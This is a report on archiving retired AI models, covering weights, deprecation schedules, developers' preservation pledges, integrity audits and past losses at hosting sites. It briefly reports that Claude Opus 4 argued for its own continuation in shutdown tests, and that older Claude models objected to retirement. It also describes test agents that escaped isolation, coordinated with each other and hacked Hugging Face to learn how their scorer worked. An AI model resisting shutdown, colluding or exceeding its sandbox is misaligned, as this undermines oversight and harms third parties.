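# Software Preservation Institutions as Precedents for Archives of AI Models

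## What a retired AI model is and what an archive would have to keep

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, own the best-known models. Most customers never hold a copy. They send text to the company's computers through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and get an answer back. When the company stops running the model, everyone outside the company loses it on the same day, whereas people who bought a book or a boxed program kept their copies. Whether an outside institution could keep retired models, as libraries keep books and software archives keep code, depends first on what it would have to keep.

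### The parts of a model

The core of a model is its weights, which are numbers that start out more or less random. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit the text, and after that they stay fixed. To answer a user, the model turns the user's words into numbers and combines those with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions.

The weights alone are a list of numbers and cannot run. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give a useful minimum for a model that an outsider can run: the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the weights receive the wrong numbers and the output is gibberish.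 The architecture is the plan of which numbers combine with which, and in what order. Inference code carries out this plan and depends on other software. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) lists PyTorch, a widely used programming library for such models, alongside training data and infrastructure as things that anyone preserving AI has to consider.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), on speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, gives a small example. Each finished model is a single file that holds the weights, configuration and tokenizer. The file is enough to restore the model, but only in a compatible version of the NeMo toolkit. Continuing the training requires separate checkpoint files with additional data. The evaluation logs, settings and checksums are stored in several places, some of them private. Many models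 also descend from other models, and a saved set of adjustments is of little use without the base model it modifies. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) argues that a curator has to record the links between models too.

Size is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Take a model with one trillion parameters (for this purpose, another word for weights) and store each in two bytes, a common format:

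1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

That fits on one ordinary hard drive. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested several open models, including one from the French company Mistral with 675 billion parameters, which by the same arithmetic takes up 1.35 terabytes. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves that figure, and companies often round the parameters in this way, a practice called quantization, to make a model cheaper to run. Quantization can change a model's answers, so a one-byte copy of a model that customers used at two bytes is not quite the same model. Michaelov and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose such details.

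Users of ChatGPT or Claude interacted with a model combined with other software. The company puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before what the user types. Filters block or alter some answers. The product may search the web, call other programs or draw on the user's earlier conversations, and a decoding rule determines how much chance affects the choice of each word. Michaelov and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell which of these parts produced a given behavior, and that most companies keep their system prompts secret. The controls available to researchers can also change. In October 2026, Anthropic removed from its API the "temperature" setting, which researchers had long used to reduce the randomness in word choice.

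An archive with only weights and inference code could thus find out what a model was capable of, but would still have to guess what the public got. System prompts and dated notes on changes to the product are small text files, and they may be the easiest useful records for a developer to hand over. Other parts cannot be saved, such as the web as it was when a model searched it in 2025.

### "Deprecated", "retired" and the pace of withdrawal

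The terms companies use to announce a model's withdrawal sound interchangeable but have different meanings. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but is due to be retired, and a retired model rejects every request. OpenAI now uses "deprecated" in much the same sense and calls the end "shutdown". As recently as August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* used "deprecation" for the whole process of retiring a model, with "sunset" as a synonym for shutdown. Microsoft, which sells access to many companies' models, uses "deprecated" in two senses. In its documentation, a deprecated model is still available to existing customers, while in its API the value "Deprecated" marks a model that no longer works for anyone. Google Cloud describes retired models as permanently deactivated.

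For an archive, a retired model is one that its developer no longer offers for general use, whatever term the company uses. These terms don't establish what happened to the weights, since even "permanently deactivated" describes a service. OpenAI tells customers they can sometimes buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which it could hardly offer without the weights, and Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its own models.

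The companies' schedules show roughly how quickly they retire models. Where a company lists no release date, this report uses the date in the version's name.

| Model version | Dated | Withdrawal | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version (Google) | May 24, 2024 | May 24, 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
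| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 (Anthropic) | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4, second version (OpenAI) | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 |

GPT-4 is the outlier. Microsoft now sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally for 18 months later, and grants no extensions. Every Claude model dated before October 2025 has passed its retirement date on Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and OpenAI six months for its main ones, but OpenAI can retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. An archive that waited for the retirement announcement before opening talks with a developer would often be too late.

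### Who wants old models

Scientists have the most measurable need for retired models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed for papers that applied a particular language model to a biomedical task, and looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42 percent of them, the model had already been retired by the time of publication or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The share is probably higher now, because the study counted GPT-4o, which made up 15 percent of all mentions, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since scheduled its retirement for January 14, 2027. The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts,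 so that step will soon be hard to repeat too.

Sarkar ran into the problem in a single project, which tested how consistently eight open models identified the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks, four of the eight had disappeared from the commercial service that ran them. Another model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar later suspected that a time limit in the test software was the cause, but could not check because the service had retired the model.

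Humanities scholars and librarians worry more broadly about the record of how people came to know things. The historian Dan Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, starts from two duties of research libraries, preservation and access. For decades, scholarship has been expanding to include new kinds of material, starting with data sets, which many funders now require researchers to keep so that others can check their conclusions. AI "workbenches" such as Anthropic's Claude Science add many more: the model, its connections to databases, files of instructions, and several AI agents working at once. Cohen doubts that naming the model and saving the transcript is enough, because identical queries to Claude returned different lists of articles, so knowing the model's name explains little about how it treated the material. The remaining option is to preserve the model itself,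 and Cohen wonders whether anyone could re-create a scholar's setup in five years, let alone fifty.

The point about chance is a good one, but chance is also a reason to keep the model. A stored model would probably not reproduce the exact list that a scholar saw in 2026. However, a later reader could run the query a thousand times to learn whether that list was typical, which no transcript can show. Cohen seems too pessimistic about size, at least for storage, because the main expense is running a very large model.

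Thomas Padilla made a related argument in *Inside Higher Ed* in April 2025. *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025) summarizes his view that archivists have long kept books, data and websites, but AI systems change constantly and run out of public view, and later scholars may have a large gap in their understanding of how AI shaped society.

Some researchers already work around the loss of retired models by saving their output beforehand. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of English and Czech text written by language models. Its compilers pay for samples from models behind an API while those models are still running. They mostly skip open-weight models, since they can store the files and generate text later. They were too late for the original GPT-3 of 2020, which they call "probably lost forever". It is certainly lost to the public, since OpenAI shut down the early GPT-3 models,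 more than two dozen of them, on January 4, 2024, but the company may have kept a copy.

Saved samples also cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask at the time. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on vale.rocks, argues that people will discover traits in future models and want to look for them in older ones, so they will need something they can still test.

Auditors need to compare versions because a model can change while keeping the same name. Michaelov and colleagues report that scores on one test of recognizing prime numbers moved by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to OpenAI's schedule, all four versions are no longer available, so nobody outside the company can investigate the cause. Providers can also switch customers to a different model automatically, as Microsoft did in March 2026 when it retired two versions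 of GPT-4o and moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1.

A 2024 keynote from the Digital Preservation Coalition, a membership body for archives and libraries, links this to accountability. AI systems contribute to decisions on immigration, insurance premiums and credit, and a person who contests such a decision needs someone who can reproduce it. The speaker was pessimistic because AI systems keep learning from their own outputs and have no steady state. That is only partly true of the hosted language models discussed here. Microsoft guarantees fixed weights for each generally available version, but the product around the model changes.

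Vale.rocks lists several reasons for retiring models: cost, obsolescence, and the tendency of some models to repeat copyrighted text or readily give dangerous instructions. Models with the last two problems are the most worth auditing later, but companies also have the most reason not to keep them.

Ordinary users want to keep using a model they like, and users of GPT-4o campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat reported one critic's reply that the model flattered people and mirrored their emotions, and that the campaign was a symptom of the problem. A last group is concerned for the models themselves. Anthropic lists risks to "model welfare" among the downsides of retirement, meaning that a model might have interests that count morally. Whether any model does is an open question, but keeping the weights costs little and avoids deleting a model before the question is answered.

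### Four things an archive might do

These groups need different things, and people who argue about "preserving AI" are often arguing about only one of four tasks.

Custody means holding the files and being responsible for their safety. It is enough for people who are worried about the models' welfare, and every other use depends on it. Custody of a hosted model requires the developer's consent, because a web crawler can copy the pages around a chatbot but not the weights behind it. For this reason, the Association of Canadian Archivists' *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future* calls collaboration with developers essential. The main objection to custody is that a copy stored at a second site gives thieves another target. This adds to the proliferation risk, which is the risk that the weights or the dangerous abilities in them reach people who would misuse them.

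Upkeep means keeping the files intact and usable. The Digital Preservation Coalition insists that preservation is a continuing activity and more than backup, so most objections to upkeep are about who pays. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters whether the file is a one-line prompt or two terabytes of weights. If a single bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely. An archive computes the hash when a file arrives, stores it separately, and repeats the calculation at intervals. If the new hash matches the stored one, the file is unchanged, which archivists call fixity.

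A file can't be reconstructed from its hash, so a developer could publish the hash of a model's weights on launch day without revealing the weights. Decades later, an archive could use that hash to show that it held the same file. A hash from after the model's retirement wouldn't connect the file with the model that the public used. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not how much or why, and even a harmless conversion to another file format produces one.

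Controlled access lets approved people use or study a model without being able to take its weights away. Most scientists and auditors are asking for this, and custody alone does not provide it. Sarkar's models were open, so other people may well have had copies of the weights while the study still could not be run as designed. The disputes about controlled access are over money and gatekeeping. In 2024, Johnson and Obradovich proposed that users pay for old models on request. An essay on vale.rocks objects that this shuts out people without funds, and that a company could turn away a journalist working on an exposé. The essay is equally doubtful about a third-party host because it expects too little demand for one.

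Release means publishing the weights so that anyone can copy them. According to vale.rocks, this is the best outcome for preservation, but companies have no incentive to release old models, which may still contain secrets useful to competitors. Few people own hardware that can run them, it adds. A more serious objection is that release cannot be undone, so a model that later proves dangerous stays in circulation. This is a reason to withhold the weights from the public, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should keep them.

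## Weights kept by their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI

No library or public archive is known to hold a retired Claude or GPT model. Cloud companies such as Amazon run some of the same models and set their own retirement dates, so a Claude model may remain available there a little longer. Whether a historian in 2050 can study one of these models depends on what Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own files. Anthropic has made a public promise about its files, and OpenAI's chief executive has made a remark about one model.

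### Anthropic's promise and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) covers the weights of all publicly released models and of all models deployed for "significant internal use moving forward". Anthropic promises to keep them "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The wording leaves out versions saved partway through training and experimental models that few employees used. A model offered only to selected customers might not count as publicly released, but heavy use inside Anthropic would still bring it under the promise. The promise covers only the weights, not the tokenizer, inference code or system prompts. Anthropic presumably keeps the code too, because it wants to be able to offer past models again.

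When Anthropic deprecates a model, it also writes a post-deployment report and stores it with the weights. Staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models, without committing to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. Among other things, it asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then produced both the procedure and a support page. The same file includes the company's analysis of how the model was deployed, which may be more useful to historians than the interview. Anthropic has promised to preserve these reports but has not committed to publishing them.

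Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users on claude.ai and by request on the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to approve these requests "liberally". Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because it had expressed an interest in sharing its "musings". The company chose Opus 3 because many users loved it and researchers found it unusually interesting, and did not promise continued access to other models. It has since retired seven more models on its own platforms. Its deprecation page lists a replacement for each and doesn't mention continued access, but it also omits the Opus 3 arrangement.

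### OpenAI and the other developers

On May 1, 2025, as OpenAI was removing GPT-4 from ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted a farewell to the model. He wrote that OpenAI would "proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive" and give them to some historians in the future. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* and LatestLY's *Goodbye GPT-4* both quote the post, which may have been partly a joke. Altman named no historians, date or conditions, and he didn't specify a version of GPT-4, although the March and June 2023 versions behaved quite differently. The promise also required nothing extra of OpenAI at the time, because the company kept selling GPT-4 through its API until October 2026 and needed the weights for that.

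OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) covered the campaign to save the model in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A petition to keep the model in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by October. Another, which asked for the weights under a noncommercial research license, had 472, so most of these users apparently cared much more about getting the service back than about the weights. In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October 11.

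Agreeing not to delete the weights would cost OpenAI almost nothing, so its silence is a little odd. Litigation may explain it. Seven lawsuits from November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, and companies facing such claims tend to say as little as possible. The lawsuits may well also oblige OpenAI to keep the weights as evidence for now. A user on OpenAI's forum asked, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, for a published policy on what happens to weights and a minimum standard of documentation before any major model is retired.

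Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made any promise about the weights of their closed models. In November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs, and that still seems right. But Meta and xAI have published the weights of some models. Meta did so with its Llama series, and the petition *Open Source GPT-4o* cites xAI's Grok-1 (March 2024) and Grok-2.5 (August 2025). Copies of these weights will probably survive whatever the developers do.

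### Bankruptcy, sale and changes of policy

Anthropic's promise to keep its weights lasts only for the company's lifetime, so it would expire just when an outside archive would matter most. If the company went bankrupt, its weights would probably be property to sell to repay creditors, and a buyer would have little reason to keep the unprofitable ones. The effect of a takeover is less clear. The promise would remain in force by its own terms if the buyer ran Anthropic as a subsidiary, but a buyer that absorbed Anthropic could argue that the company's lifetime was over.

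In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about the character and values it wants its models to have, Anthropic repeated its pledge to keep their weights. It allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. It adds that it will try to keep the weights even after the company is gone, but does not name anyone who would take them over.

Anthropic could also change its mind, since outsiders can do little to enforce a statement on a website. Häggström even argues in *On model weight preservation* that it should break the promise if a model proves dangerous enough. But Anthropic has an unusual reason to keep its word, because the promise is meant partly to make retirement less alarming to models, and that works only if later models can believe it. The company worries about how models behave when they expect to be replaced. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued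 for its continued existence, and its aversion to shutdown led it to misbehave when it had no other options. As The Decoder reports, the constitution contains commitments from the company to Claude, and Anthropic trains Claude on documents of this kind. Altman's post has no such support, and another chief executive could ignore it.

Both companies also decide who may study their old models. The Opus 3 arrangement is a working example of controlled access. It is enough for many experiments, but it does not let researchers inspect the model's internal calculations. OpenAI does not yet have a way for the historians Altman mentioned to apply for access.

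### Storage without access

Anima Labs, a small research group that studies language models, thinks that storing the weights is not enough. In *On Deprecations*, its founders, Tessera and Janus (2025), object to retiring models even though they assume that developers will keep the weights. They argue that if a model could be brought back but never is, the loss is in practice permanent. Unlike a library's books, which can be read at any time, a model has to run before anyone can learn something new from it. Meanwhile, the working habits and communities that formed around the model break up, and restoring the file years later does not restore them.

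Starlight (2026) makes a related case on the group's behalf in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, although the founders did not review the essay before publication. It draws on interviews in which older Claude models strongly objected to their retirement. Newer models objected less, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation. Anthropic warns that such answers depend on the interview's context, so they are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Still, the essay shows that keeping the weights will not satisfy everyone concerned about model welfare.

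Another essay, *Model Weight Preservation is not enough*, argues that developers should also save conversations, because if a model has experiences, they would occur in particular conversations. Historians might also value these records, which would show how people used the model. Conversations take up little space, but many contain private information that users may want to delete.

Anthropic's answer to the demand for access is cost, which it says grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Some rough arithmetic shows why storage is so much easier to promise. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical cloud price, storing a two-terabyte model costs about $480 a year. To answer questions, the model has to sit in the memory of specialized chips. With 192 gigabytes per chip, it needs at least 11 of them, even if only one person is using it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour,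 the cost of keeping the model available all year is:

11 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $289,000

That is about 600 times the cost of storage, and every additional model of this size needs its own chips.

Tessera and Janus reply that old models need fewer machines as demand falls, and that customers could pay in advance for dedicated capacity at a cloud company. They also point out that when Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.6, it was still used more than several newer models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Popularity can be hard to judge from a developer's own figures. OpenAI justified removing GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day. According to 量子位, campaigners objected that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all.

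Cost is a strong reason not to keep every model permanently available to the public, but a much weaker reason not to offer access by appointment. If researchers booked 100 hours a year, the same chips would cost $3,300. The larger expense may be the engineers who keep old software working, and Tessera and Janus themselves think most of the cost comes from software and complexity. They propose handing old models to a nonprofit foundation, or to a team within the company that specializes in running models for few users. Anima Labs and Upward Spiral have publicly offered to help set up such a foundation.

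### Proving that a file still exists

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently check whether it still has the weights. Publishing a hash would not settle the matter, because a company could delete the weights, keep the hash and publish it again every year. A useful check has to be impossible to pass without the file. Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced one in 2007, called proof of retrievability, for people who store large files on someone else's computers. No AI developer appears to use it for retired weights. One version would work like this:

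1. The developer cuts the file into blocks, say 500 million blocks of 4 kilobytes for a two-terabyte model. It hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It records that hash in a public register as the file's fingerprint.
2. At each audit, an outsider picks several hundred block numbers at random. The developer cannot predict them, so it has to keep the whole file.
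3. The developer produces those blocks, along with the 29 hashes that connect each one to the fingerprint. The auditor repeats the hashing, which leads to the registered fingerprint only if the block is unchanged.

In this simple form, the auditor sees the chosen blocks, which total less than two megabytes for 460 challenges. The developer can avoid revealing even those by answering with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the developer has blocks matching the fingerprint.

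The audit is cheap because it checks only a sample. Suppose that 1 percent of the blocks are missing. Each random challenge has a 99 percent chance of hitting an intact block, and the developer escapes detection only if all 460 do:

0.99^460 ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percent

The audit therefore finds the loss with about 99 percent probability, whatever the size of the file.

Smaller losses are harder to detect. If only 0.01 percent of the blocks are missing, which is still 200 megabytes, 460 challenges detect the loss less than 5 percent of the time. Error-correcting codes make such losses repairable. Before registering the file, the developer adds extra blocks calculated from the original ones. In the simplest version, the developer stores two numbers and their sum, and can recover any one of the three from the other two. With a good code and about 2 percent more data, a developer can in principle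 rebuild the whole file after losing any 1 percent of its blocks. The audit will usually detect losses too large to repair.

The proof cannot show that the registered file is the real model. A developer could register two terabytes of random numbers and keep them intact for decades. An auditor has to rule this out at the start, preferably while the model is still on sale, by running the registered file on the developer's machines and comparing its answers with those of the public service. This requires the developer's cooperation, partly because the answers vary randomly and customers can no longer reduce that variation in Anthropic's newer models. After the model is retired, the auditor would have only old transcripts for comparison.

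The weights never leave the developer, so the method creates no second copy for thieves to steal, but it also provides no backup. If a fire destroys the developer's only copy, the next audit will detect the loss but cannot restore the model.

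## Code and models lost when hosting services close or fail

Many software collections have disappeared or nearly disappeared. Common causes were a company closing a free service, a publisher taking something down, or an intruder making a collection unusable, while fire was rarely to blame. Somebody usually saved the files, but some of the methods that worked for public code would be disastrous for a closed model.

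### Google Code, Gitorious and Bitbucket

Programmers keep much of the world's public source code on free hosting sites, which last only as long as their owners are willing to pay for them. When Gitorious, one of the larger sites, was closing in mid-2015, Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code, had no servers ready. Archive Team, a loose group of volunteers who copy websites before they shut down, saved the code and had given the nonprofit a full copy by July 2016, according to Software Heritage's *Gitorious content is safe thanks to the Archive Team* (2016).

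Google closed Google Code in stages over 2015 and 2016 and helped Software Heritage preserve the projects hosted there. In *Google Code content now safely collected*, Software Heritage thanks Google executive Vint Cerf and reports collecting more than 1.4 million projects. Nobody could search them yet, because Software Heritage still had to write some of the software to import them.

Bitbucket, a hosting site owned by Atlassian, stayed open but dropped support for Mercurial, a program for tracking changes to code, and in 2020 deleted the projects that used it. Octobus, a company that specializes in Mercurial, copied them first, with money from the NLnet Foundation. David (2020) counted 244,609 public projects in *Archiving Bitbucket Content*. Their repositories took up 5.5 terabytes, a little less than three of the two-terabyte models in the earlier examples. Octobus put the raw files online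 in August 2020, and Software Heritage finished the full import on October 14, 2021, according to its *Archive changelog*.

David's count also gives a rough loss rate. Between February and late May 2020, 27,662 repositories disappeared from public view, or 8.5 percent of a total that evidently includes wikis as well as code. The permanent loss was smaller, because some owners had only made their repositories private and others had presumably moved their code elsewhere before the deadline. But all of these repositories disappeared before Atlassian deleted anything, so an archive that started copying in the last week would have missed them.

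Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, now depend heavily on one host, Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced in September that the chipmaker would buy the company, which has more than 3 million models, for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The companies still hope to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). There is no sign that Nvidia wants to shut the site down. But Google was also rich when it closed Google Code, and Huang's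 promise doesn't oblige Nvidia to pay for storage indefinitely.

Few developers have prepared for such a closure. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov et al., 2026) surveyed 89 models trained on satellite images and similar data. Developers had published weights for 63 of them, and only one of those 63 (1.6 percent) had a permanent deposit with a DOI, an identifier meant to keep leading to the same item even if its web address changes. Nearly all the rest were on GitHub, where an owner can delete a repository at any time. These models are not lost, and the field is narrow, but research scientists are the people one would most expect to make a proper deposit.

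A model can also be hard to use while it is still online. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation, and call such models "effectively lost". That is a little strong, because until the weights are gone, a patient researcher can still run a model to see what it does, and the paper itself proposes inferring a model's origins and abilities from its weights.

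### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and withdrawal by the publisher

In late August 2024, the New York company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", but it may have had another reason. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the Stanford researcher David Thiel had called for withdrawing models that could still produce child abuse imagery, and that Stanford had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

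After Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Hugging Face, programs that fetched the model from its old address stopped working. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access to the missing page, and another user recommended a repository with the same content. Hugging Face shows that this community copy was online by September 7, 2024, and lists 2.36 million downloads for it. The withdrawal broke some links but hardly affected the supply of the model. This helped anyone who needed to repeat an experiment, but it defeated the purpose of a withdrawal on safety grounds.

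Volunteers have rescued other models that many people would rather see disappear. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users then organized an archiving effort and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A library could have kept a few for researchers under restricted access and refused the rest, but a crowd of volunteers has no policy for making such choices.

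Withdrawal is much more effective when customers never had a copy. *The Political Threats of Vanishing Culture* (Menna and Bailey, 2026) describes how the publisher Wiley withdrew 1,300 e-books in 2022 from a collection that George Washington University subscribed to, without notice and just before the autumn term. The university had rented access to the books and had no copies of its own. Users of a retired Claude or GPT model likewise have no copy of it.

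### Attacks on the British Library, the Internet Archive and Hugging Face

In October 2023, a criminal group called Rhysida broke into the British Library's network, copied files and encrypted or destroyed many of its systems. The attack escalated because an administrator account had no multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in, according to the *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Rhysida offered the stolen documents for sale, then published almost 600 gigabytes of data on November 30. Computer Weekly's *British Library opens up over ransomware attack to help others* reports a January 2024 estimate that recovery would cost up to £7 million.

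In its review, published in March 2024, the library said it had secure copies of its digital collections but lacked working systems on which to restore them. It blamed the slow recovery mainly on its dependence on old software and equipment.

The British Library's partner institutions regained access to electronic legal deposit, the e-books and digital journals that publishers must by law give to certain libraries, in March 2025, according to the library's annual report. Readers at the British Library itself had to wait until April 9, 2026, about two and a half years after the attack. The library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026) says they can view the material only on reading-room computers. The partner institutions had lost access too because the libraries, though in different cities, did not run independent services. An archive of models could easily repeat this mistake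 by keeping perfect copies of the weights but only one system able to run them.

The Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine, was already fighting copyright lawsuits when attackers stole the account details of about 31 million users in October 2024. A flood of junk traffic knocked the site offline at about the same time. The Wayback Machine returned within days, though it could not save new pages at first, and the collections appear to have survived intact.

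In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They got in through a malicious dataset, which ran their code when Hugging Face's computers processed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models.

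Any archive of models should worry about intrusion by the same route, because it has to open and check what people deposit. Some older file formats for weights can also carry hidden code.

### BitTorrent archives of open-weight models

Some volunteers now copy open-weight models before an emergency. They use BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. The downloader's software checks each piece against its hash. One seeder, a person who keeps sharing a complete copy, is enough to keep a model available if they are reliable.

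*LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes LibreAGI, a volunteer network for storing AI models. Members apply to join and earn credits for the models they share, depending on size and time. A model with only one copy left earns four times the base rate, a clever way to counter volunteers' tendency to store what is already popular. LibreAGI also publishes a signed catalog from which others could rebuild the network if it disappeared. Alvy mentions two similar projects, LLM Torrents and DrForbin.

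These archives are more fragile than advertised. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links that "can never be taken down" and lists more than 669,000 eligible models. Yet the trending models on its front page had between one and nine seeders each, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, had one. Volunteers have no obligation to keep seeding. The torrents can also draw on Hugging Face's own servers, so it is still unproven that most of them would survive without the site.

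Still, the method suits open weights because it requires almost no trust in the volunteers. If a volunteer altered a file, its hash would no longer match, and the weights can't be leaked because they are already public. If one volunteer drops out, another can take over.

With closed weights, every volunteer could use, sell or publish the model. The hash would still prove that a copy was genuine, but that would mainly help a buyer. Meta was far more cautious in early 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, yet they were on BitTorrent within about a week. ITPro's *Calls for AI models to be stored on Bitcoin gain traction* describes a developer's appeal to spread LLaMA further through BitTorrent and the Bitcoin blockchain so that it would stay free forever. The features that protect a model from closure and censorship also keep its owner from removing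 stolen copies.

### More copies, more chances of theft

Every additional copy of a model makes loss less likely and theft more likely. An archive can replace a destroyed copy as long as another remains, but a thief needs only one copy, and nobody can undo the theft.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction and a 1 percent chance of theft every year, independently of the others, and that the archive replaces destroyed copies at the end of each year. With *n* copies, the risks over 30 years are:

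Loss of the model: 1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ)³⁰

At least one theft: 1 − 0.99³⁰ⁿ

| Copies | Model lost within 30 years | Weights stolen within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 45% |
| 3 | 3% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 78% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 99.8% |

The first three copies provide nearly all the protection against loss. Further copies of closed weights add to the risk of theft and give very little extra protection, whereas volunteers with open weights can ignore the last column. Better security at each site helps more than cutting a copy. If the yearly chance of theft at each site fell to 0.1 percent, three copies would carry a 30-year risk of about 9 percent. The calculation assumes that the sites fail separately, and the British Library's partners show how easily that assumption can fail. Three sites that share software and administrators may be little safer than a single site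 against an attacker who wants to destroy the files, and no safer against an attacker who wants to steal them.

The attacks on public collections look mild partly because most of the material in them was not secret. Rhysida published 600 gigabytes, enough for a model with 300 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. The British Library could recover by rebuilding its systems, but a developer whose closed weights had appeared on the dark web could not make them secret again.

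Encryption would not fully remove the conflict. A developer could encrypt the weights, give the encrypted file to thousands of volunteers and keep only the key. But if the developer lost the key, every copy would be useless, and if the key leaked, every volunteer would have the model. Splitting the key among five institutions, so that any three could rebuild it, would reduce both risks. The volunteers would still have the file, though, and if someone broke the encryption in 2045, nobody could recall the copies. Three well-guarded sites could provide a backup without taking that large risk.

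## Software Heritage, a universal archive of source code

Software Heritage tries to collect all published source code. It took in the code from Gitorious, Google Code and Bitbucket, but such rescues are a small part of its work. It has run for ten years on a mixture of public and corporate money. An archive of AI models could copy much of this approach. The main difference is that Software Heritage collects files that are already public, so it has little confidential material to protect.

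### Inria, UNESCO and the search for independence

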